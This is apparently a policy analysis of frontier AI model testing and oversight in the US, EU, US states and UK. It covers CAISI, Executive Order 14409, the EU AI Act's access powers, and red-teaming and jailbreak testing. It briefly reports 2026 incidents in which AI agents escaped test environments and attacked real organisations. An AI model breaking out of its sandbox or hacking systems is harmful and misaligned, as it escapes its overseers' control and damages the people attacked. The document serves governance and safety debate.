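CAISI's standards and its agreements with developers are voluntary, so unlike the AI Office, it can't make a company do anything. If CAISI finds that a model is dangerous, the developer can still release it, and no other federal agency has to act on the finding.

A finding therefore matters only if somebody with power over the model, such as its developer or a government buyer, decides to use it.

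### Who can act on a finding

The best-documented results have come from advice to companies. OpenAI, for example, fixed ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report. The Commerce Department has also made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in government. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes this as a move away from the earlier institute's work with academics and civil society groups.

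Government purchasing could put more pressure on a company, because a department can refuse to buy a model that does badly in tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that on 5 June 2026 President Trump told the national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, robust and controllable. CAISI's hijacking tests would be useful evidence of whether a system meets those requirements.

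But the best-known purchasing dispute of 2026 seems to have had nothing to do with test results. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. According to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), part of Hegseth's department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview anyway.

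Officials can also restrict a model on national security grounds. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Anthropic's new models under export controls, which limit what a company may supply to foreigners, because of concerns that the models could carry out cyberattacks. The dispute led to the withdrawal of the company's Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon had taken its worries about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after about two weeks.

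It is hard to tell how much CAISI influenced these decisions. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, held technical meetings in Washington during the dispute, but neither Axios nor Mitchell reports that a CAISI finding started or ended it. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment may have helped get the controls lifted, but it is Anthropic's summary of its tester's opinion. Outsiders can't tell what "extraordinarily strong" means without knowing how many hours CAISI's experts spent on their attacks and how often they succeeded.

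### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, shortly before the export controls, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on testing frontier models. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

In the order, Trump told three departments to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't call for tests of safeguards or conduct. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't be covered.

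The table shows who does what. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and "Secretary of War" is the administration's title for the Defense Secretary.

| Task | Officials in charge | Officials they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the classified tests and the threshold | Treasury Secretary; Secretary of War, through the NSA's director; Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA's director | National Cyber Director; the President's assistant for science and technology; Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director |
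| Make the "determination" | The NSA's director | National Cyber Director; the assistant for science and technology; CISA's director; others from the Department of War |
| Design a voluntary framework with developers | The same three secretaries | National Cyber Director; the assistant for science and technology; Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director |

The order leaves unclear what the NSA's director determines, because the preceding sentence covers both the choice of a threshold and the sharing of results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took the director's power to be about sharing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that the director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The most literal reading gives the director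 the final say on the threshold. In practice this comes close to the Federation's reading, because whoever sets the threshold largely decides which models are covered.

The order doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST's director, and doesn't include the department among those the NSA's director consults about the determination. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the order with a draft from May and finds that the White House added the Commerce Secretary's consulting role afterwards. CAISI's staff may still do some of the testing, since the centre has a role in the administration's plans for testing models before deployment, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA.

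A participating developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the company and the government choose together. These partners get the model early, possibly well before the public does, so that they can strengthen their own defences. If a company planned to supply its partners on 1 September and everyone else on 1 October, the government could start testing on 2 August.

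According to BGR, the May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Thirty days is enough for automated tests and probably for a round of expert red-teaming, which took AISI several weeks. It is too short for the repeated attacks and fixes that AISI and OpenAI carried out between May and August 2025.

Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for AI models. But he left federal departments' existing legal powers intact, and within about two weeks Lutnick used the Commerce Department's export powers against Anthropic. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other companies. Developers deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme therefore had to consider that the government could still restrict their models by other means.

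Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but backed by significant new institutions. CAISI had already been testing models before release under Trump, so the law firm goes too far in calling the order the administration's first direct involvement in such testing.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, sees several possible gaps in the scheme. Major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. Storing sensitive details of many companies' models in government systems would also make those systems a more attractive target for attackers.

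### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the voluntary framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not released the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. An official said the work had met the order's deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

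Officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies at the White House the next day. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies had agreed to it and the administration didn't plan to publish it. It was apparently still secret in October, when the Federation of American Scientists complained that there was no public definition of a covered model or public standard for choosing trusted partners.

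The contents are known only through unnamed sources, who told reporters that the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. Nolan's source said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies should submit models that are almost ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review them. The government learns more about the version people will use by testing a nearly finished model, but the company has less time to fix anything serious.

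The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log access to them. The company's own staff might have only limited access during the review. Limiting their access could be valuable, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists. It could also give companies a strong reason not to volunteer, since their engineers would lose the use of their best model for up to 30 days.

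The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have reached DeepSeek or Moonshot AI before a release, but it could have covered American developers of open-weight models. Early testing is especially useful for these models, because a developer can't undo their release. Some smaller companies also object to the exclusion because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

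The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about AI policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about excessive regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated in secret. Both complaints are reasonable, because a company that wasn't part of the negotiations can't tell from the published order whether the scheme would be too weak or too burdensome.

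### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to ensure that the models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the controls work, an independent outsider will assess them, and a committee of the company's board will oversee both. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also quotes a statement that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into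 law as the technology develops.

The promise about hacking is a welcome response to the summer's incidents. Unlike the classified tests under the June order, it covers conduct as well as capability. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could hire auditors who used very different tests, and both could truthfully report that an independent evaluator had approved their controls.

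The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which would reduce that problem. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because competitors would be agreeing on how to behave.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves", and Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The Accord may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments can gradually change what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign. For example, if a company's agent damaged somebody's computers, the victim's lawyers might ask why the company had no outside evaluator when its competitors did.

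On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate AI policy, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force has 120 days to report, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

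The Force first met in mid-October. It adopted a charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The government now gets this information only if companies volunteer it.

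Clayton said after the meeting that the Force had set out a "protocol and path" to ensure companies carry out the Accord. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies. CAISI would be an obvious choice for that work, since it already has agreements with most signatories, but it was in poor condition to take it on.

### CAISI's money, leadership and silence

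CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. That implies a budget of roughly $80 million for AISI. The difference in testing capacity may be smaller, because AISI also pays for research on subjects such as persuasion. Still, $10 million is very little for this work. If a specialist cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, the 700,000 hours of computing that OpenAI used to look for jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models would have cost about a tenth of CAISI's annual budget.

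OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This is some evidence that companies find it useful, though they may also prefer a helpful voluntary tester to a regulator.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and dropped him within days. It then appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and still held both jobs in November, according to the Associated Press.

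Reports that the White House was taking more control of CAISI began before Fall left. On 12 October, Reuters summarised a report in The Information that in about April Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. The Information also said the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

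The two accounts may describe the same change. Neither is official, since both rely on unnamed sources. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress or the public to examine than a published transfer of staff, because no document sets out who may give the staff orders.

CAISI was probably told to stop publishing its evaluations by early June, though news accounts leave some confusion about the date. The Associated Press mentions August only as the month when Congress started asking why CAISI had stopped publishing them. Senator Budd had already written to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June about reports that somebody had directed CAISI to stop, citing a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June.

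CAISI continued publishing for a time after the ban. It published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI on 23 July. The ban may have included an exception for Chinese models, or officials may have applied it gradually. June is still the best date for the instruction. The best date for the end of publication is late July, because the Kimi K3 assessment seems to have been the last of CAISI's own evaluations to be published.

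The policy changed abruptly. When CAISI signed three more testing agreements in early May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the government as deepening its oversight of AI. About five weeks later, the press reported that the White House had reined in CAISI.

### The case for secrecy and for moving closer to the White House

A government has good reasons to keep parts of its test results secret. A report explaining how testers broke a model's safeguards could help a criminal do the same. Secrecy also keeps test questions out of models' training data. Companies might refuse to share their secrets if they expected them to appear in a public report. Even Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish, accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign governments might try to steal American technology.

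These reasons apply much less to scores. The bookshop owner could announce that hired testers got her assistant to reveal 12 out of 100 endings, and keep their methods secret. AISI did much the same when it published how often Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network. A score can still be sensitive, for instance if criminals could use it to find the model that is best at hacking. But criminals can test publicly available models themselves, so this is mainly a reason to delay publication until after the model's release.

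Secrecy about the method also keeps outsiders from spotting mistakes in the tests. If the NSA's testers set their computing budget too low, for example, a dangerous model might fall below the threshold, and no independent researcher could catch the error.

The argument for bringing CAISI closer to the White House is mainly about influence. A White House official told The Information that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. The June dispute with Anthropic gives some support to this argument. Axios reported that Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross were involved in the response and that Bessent and Cairncross clashed over it. A testing centre several levels down in one department could easily be ignored in such a dispute.

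The executive order strengthens this argument. The NSA's director must consult Cairncross and the President's assistant for science and technology before making the determination, but doesn't have to consult anyone at Commerce. CAISI officials who worked for Cairncross might therefore have more say over which models the government covers than they would at NIST.

Some people told the Associated Press that closeness might also bring money. So far this is only a hope, and Congress could increase CAISI's budget without moving its staff. The centre's position in the Commerce Department hadn't made it secure either. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay from early 2025, says that nearly all the institute's staff were on probation when the new administration suggested that agencies consider dismissing such employees, though the dismissals didn't happen. The essay argues for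 keeping the institute and increasing its funding, because the government needs to know what harm a determined attacker could do with AI.

### The case for independence and publication

Critics of the move fear that officials close to the President will change or tone down CAISI's findings to please the industry. The Associated Press found no example of this, but it would be hard to detect if CAISI publishes nothing. CAISI's earlier reports allowed outsiders to check officials' claims. Readers could compare Lutnick's remarks about DeepSeek with CAISI's evaluation, for example, but they had no report to consult when Anthropic quoted CAISI's opinion of the company's safeguards.

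Budd makes a more practical case for publication, arguing that open results help other researchers build on CAISI's work and that its findings on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid insecure models. Publication is also the only way CAISI can influence people who have no contact with the government, including most AI users.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objects to treating model safety mainly as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He told the Associated Press that this overshadows risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. The June order illustrates his point because it provides only for tests of cyber ability.

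The Federation of American Scientists makes a narrower objection to the order itself. On its reading, the NSA's director sets the standard for covered models and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. If the director set the threshold too high and a dangerous model fell below it, only the director could formally correct the mistake. The consultations the order requires are a partial safeguard, but the people consulted are all inside the government and can't overrule the director.

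The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should assess how the government evaluates frontier models. These centres already do classified work, and their contracts restrict outside business, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a company or hospital could see why the government had turned it down.

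This would be a clear improvement, and it would keep the tests themselves secret. But the assessors would be more independent of the industry than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays them under other contracts. The NSA also has its own interest in frontier models, because Trump has told the national security agencies to make the most advanced ones widely available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a powerful hacking model may not be the best judge of how widely others should have access to it. An assessor answerable to Congress would be better placed to challenge the agency.

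Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, questions what purpose a government tester serves if companies also hire their own evaluators under the Accord. One answer is that a company can limit a private evaluator's access or stop using it. CAISI's access is also voluntary, so the difference is smaller than it should be, but a government tester doesn't need to win the company's next contract.

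Some politicians want to settle these questions by law. Representative Lori Trahan argues that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", and she co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set up a civilian-led federal system. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill also includes independent third-party evaluation. CAISI has little protection without such a law, since the Commerce Department created it at one president's direction and officials under another stopped its publications without asking Congress.

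## Legal duties and powers to test in the EU, the US states and the UK

While Congress considers the FRONTIER Act, the European Union and several American states already have laws on testing frontier models. Britain has the best-known government tester but no such law.

A law can require a developer to test its own model, require it to let outsiders test the model, or give a regulator the power to test without the developer's consent. Suppose a town wants to stop the bookshop's AI assistant from spoiling novels. It could require the owner to try to make the assistant reveal endings before every update. She knows the assistant better than anyone, but she may stop testing when the launch date arrives. The town could also require her to let an outsider test it, who would have less reason to stop, unless she chooses and pays him. Or it could send an inspector with a legal right to test the assistant.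 He would be independent of the owner, but he would only be useful if he were good at getting the assistant to reveal endings.

| | Must the developer test? | Must it let outsiders test? | Can the government test without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if the model poses a systemic risk | Not under the Act itself, but signatories of the Code of Practice usually must | Yes |
| California (SB 53) | Indirectly: it must publish how it assesses catastrophic risk and then do what it published | No, but it must disclose how far outsiders took part | No |
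| United Kingdom | No | No | No |

### The developer's duty in Europe

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act contains the duty closest to red-teaming. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those whose failures could harm public health, security or society on a large scale. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

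Article 55 doesn't specify how many hours the attackers should spend, what result is good enough or whether anyone outside the company should take part. Its phrase "state of the art" does let the standard rise as testing improves. A computing budget that was normal for a cyber test in 2024 would be hard to defend now that AISI has shown how much newer models gain from a larger one. But a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about what the standard requires at a given time.

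The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is much more specific than Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The code is voluntary, and a developer can use it to show that it complies with Article 55 until a European standard is ready. A developer that follows neither the code nor a European standard has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

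Companies that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security agree to test what a model can do when pushed as hard as a realistic attacker would push it. They give their evaluators versions with few safeguards for this purpose. As a separate test, they agree to check whether their safeguards can be bypassed, and to make them strong enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking.

Signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators before release, with two exceptions. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, it must treat the lack of outside evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. After release, signatories commit to giving enough outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version.

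The company still chooses the evaluator and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it decides the risk is unacceptable, the Code commits it to reducing the risk before going ahead, if necessary by not releasing the model. This commitment goes further than AISI's five-step procedure, but both have the weakness that they set no pass mark for safeguards.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, told reporters in Lisbon that using external experts is a legal obligation, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That goes further than Article 55, which doesn't mention external experts. The difference is small for a company that has signed the Code, but one that hasn't could argue that very thorough internal testing is an adequate alternative, and the Commission would have to explain why it wasn't.

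### The Commission's power to test

The Commission can also test a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so only if the documents it has requested don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The most obvious trigger for a risk investigation is a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* gives the panel's size as 60 independent experts and names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser.

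The European Commission settled the practical details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission can demand the model's parameters, its source code, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. This access may match that of the developer's own employees. On paper, it is more than AISI or CAISI is known to have received under any voluntary agreement.

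The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the Commission's testers do. A company that could read the testers' attacks as they happened might block those particular attacks, which would make its safeguards look stronger in the final result than they are. But without the logs, the company loses information it could have used to fix weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, worked closely with government testers during the tests.

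The Commission can have independent experts do the testing on its behalf. When judging their independence, it must consider any contract they had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible but could be awkward, because several of the organisations with the most experience of attacking frontier models earn money by testing them for developers. A past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to weigh skill against independence case by case.

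A developer that refuses access may be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's substantive rules, giving misleading information and ignoring an order to fix a problem. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the company and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

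The Commission also has powers that take effect faster than a fine. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have infringed the Act.

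### Does the Act apply before release?

In the July 2026 incidents, agents attacked real organisations during tests. The developer may have had no duties under the Act when its model escaped the test environment, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. It is unclear whether that exclusion covers a model being tested in a laboratory.

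Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't specify timing. The Commission's power to prevent a model from reaching the market supports Stan's reading, because that power would be of little use if the Commission could never act before release. But the power comes from an implementing regulation, and a court would probably not let the Commission use such a regulation to widen the definition in the Act.

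According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament see a gap in current rules, which they argue don't apply to research, testing or development. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said, more narrowly, that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

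The Commission's reading has practical appeal, because an agent that attacks people's computers does the same harm whether or not it was on sale. But it fits the definition less well, since the exclusion depends on what the developer was using the model for, not where the effects occurred, and an escape doesn't put a model on the market in any ordinary sense. The reading also does little for prevention, because the rules would apply only after something had gone wrong.

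The Commission has two better arguments. A company that tests a model it already sells in Europe can't easily rely on an exclusion for models that aren't yet on the market. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, so a company could be at fault for poor risk assessment even if the harm happened in a laboratory. People familiar with the Commission's plans made a similar point in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. But these arguments depend on the details of each incident, and the lawmakers who see a gap have the stronger case when a model has never been on sale. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October, and only a court can settle it.

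### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

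The Office began by formally requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, whereas Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in Europe and 29 August was a Saturday. One group of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

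The companies replied, and the Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in October according to Bloomberg. Virkkunen told reporters that further questions had gone out on Friday 6 November, so there may have been two rounds. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

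Any system of self-reporting is seriously limited because a company can't report an incident it hasn't detected. AISI took up to three days in July to notice its own agents' activity.

In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would allow it to work towards a fine, but wouldn't mean that it had found an infringement.

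There is no public sign that the AI Office has yet used Article 92 to test a model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ran the tests that EU officials have announced, using access obtained through negotiation. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May 2026, and the two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of that access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had already given the agency access to its models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

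American export restrictions contributed to the delay, and they expose a weakness in the EU's power. If the Commission ordered a company to hand over a model and the US government forbade it, the company would have to break one law or the other, and an American company would probably obey its own government. An EU official admitted to AFP that the problem could arise again. The Commission could still keep the model off the European market, but without having tested it.

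Staffing is another constraint. According to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, and the whole AI Office has about 125. Benifei considers this staffing nowhere near enough. If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, and all 36 did nothing else, the unit could complete 24 a year. That would cover the most important models, but the staff also have to follow up incidents and read the companies' documents. Outside experts could add capacity quickly if the Commission pays for them.

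The Office has used its power to ask companies questions, which produces their own accounts of their tests, but it hasn't used the power that would let it check those accounts. The EU therefore can't yet show whether compulsion makes companies less helpful to testers, as defenders of voluntary access fear.

### What the American states require

The state laws rely much more on disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to check this work.

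When the company releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and states the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Neither the public nor the state can demand to test the model.

A bad test result has no automatic consequence under SB 53. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to publish what the law requires. A company that finds a dangerous flaw, describes it honestly and stays within its framework can still release the model. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to break. Publication reduces that incentive somewhat, because critics can compare companies' frameworks.

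New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, mostly follows California's law. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days, and repeated violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. New York assigns oversight to a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. With its own staff, the office may read the companies' documents more closely than an emergency agency with many other duties, but it will still rely on the companies' own accounts.

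Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Their usefulness will depend on whether auditors attack the model to see if its safeguards hold or only check that the company followed its own procedures. Suppose the bookshop's rule is to try 50 questions on the assistant before each update. An auditor who only checks procedures will give the owner a clean report if she asked all 50, even if the assistant would have revealed the murderer on the fifty-first.

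Annual audits are also too infrequent for the pace of releases. If a company releases a major model every three months and an auditor visits once a year, up to three models in four may be on sale before any auditor sees them. Models released at random times during the year would wait an average of six months for an audit. An audit could still catch a company that habitually cuts corners, but it can't replace a test before release.

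Two Californian bills from 2025 deal with AI auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state license private organisations to certify AI models. The original version would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. That would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier, unless the state was willing to withdraw licences. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report misconduct, and rules against conflicts of interest. It would make audits more trustworthy but would not require companies to have them.

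### Embedded evaluators and the case for a government tester

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and follow its models during development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pledge in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could address some weaknesses of annual audits. They can see a model months before its release, watch how staff use it internally and ask the engineers why a test produced an odd result. If agents begin to behave badly in training, someone outside the management chain may learn of it the same day. None of the state laws gives an official this kind of access.

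An evaluator who works beside a company's staff for a year may also come to share their assumptions. The pledges will be most useful if evaluators are allowed to publish their findings, or at least warn a government, without the company's permission. If they can only advise the company, its decisions may improve, but outsiders will have no better evidence than before.

Even where companies have auditors and embedded evaluators, a government tester can add its secret knowledge of threats and run the same test on every company's model. If one company's auditor needs six hours to find a universal jailbreak and another's needs 20, the difference may come from the auditors rather than the models. Having one team attack both models, with similar access to each, would remove much of that doubt. A government can also test the auditors by attacking a model they have approved and counting the serious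 flaws they missed.

Repeating all the routine work would be a poor use of a small public budget. CAISI or AISI could leave most automated tests to private evaluators, check a sample of them and concentrate on the subjects where secret knowledge matters most. That would work only if the private evaluators handed over their full methods and results, which the pledges don't guarantee.

### Britain's advisory model

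AISI uses ordinary working relationships to get its findings to people who can act on them. Its staff can brief ministers directly, as officials in any government department can. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on their defences. AISI's testers tell companies about flaws, sometimes within hours, while everyone else depends on what AISI publishes.

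Ministers can use a finding to press a company, to warn the operators of hospitals or power stations, or to decide what the government buys. Regulators can act under the laws they already enforce, for example if a product breaks data protection rules. But no minister or regulator has a general power to delay the release of a frontier model because AISI has broken the model's safeguards.

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator. Its case is based on severe risks to human rights, so it covers much more than frontier testing. People harmed by AI systems need enforceable rules, and AISI can't order a company to change anything or compensate anyone.

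A statute on testing would matter most when a company is unwilling to cooperate. AISI relies on companies' goodwill for access, and that can vary from one model to the next. In September an unnamed source told Bloomberg that AISI hadn't received Mythos 5.1. AISI's October study of agents' conduct included that model, so any gap was short, but with a legal right to access, AISI wouldn't have had to wait for the company to agree.

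Defenders of the advisory model can point to the same episode, in which AISI was among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos, while the EU spent the summer negotiating despite having a detailed law. They also worry that companies would share less with an institute that could fine them. An advisory body can also change its methods in a week, whereas a badly drafted statute might write one year's methods into law.

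The comparison with the EU is weaker than it looks, though, because the EU's power to demand access began only in August, and the Commission negotiated instead of using it. Britain also has a longer record of testing and closer security ties with the United States, which may explain its early access better than the lack of a statute does. The concern about mixing science with punishment is more convincing, but it is a reason to separate the two jobs. Parliament could give a regulator the power to require access to models and delay releases, and leave AISI to test and advise. AISI's staff would then have a legal minimum to fall back on, without having to decide on penalties themselves.

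### A universal jailbreak one week before release

Suppose that a week before a company plans to release a model in Europe, the United States and Britain, a tester finds a universal jailbreak after five hours of work. The jailbreak gets detailed answers to almost every request in a set about biological weapons. The company's engineers think a proper fix will take ten days, so the company must either delay the release or go ahead with a known flaw.

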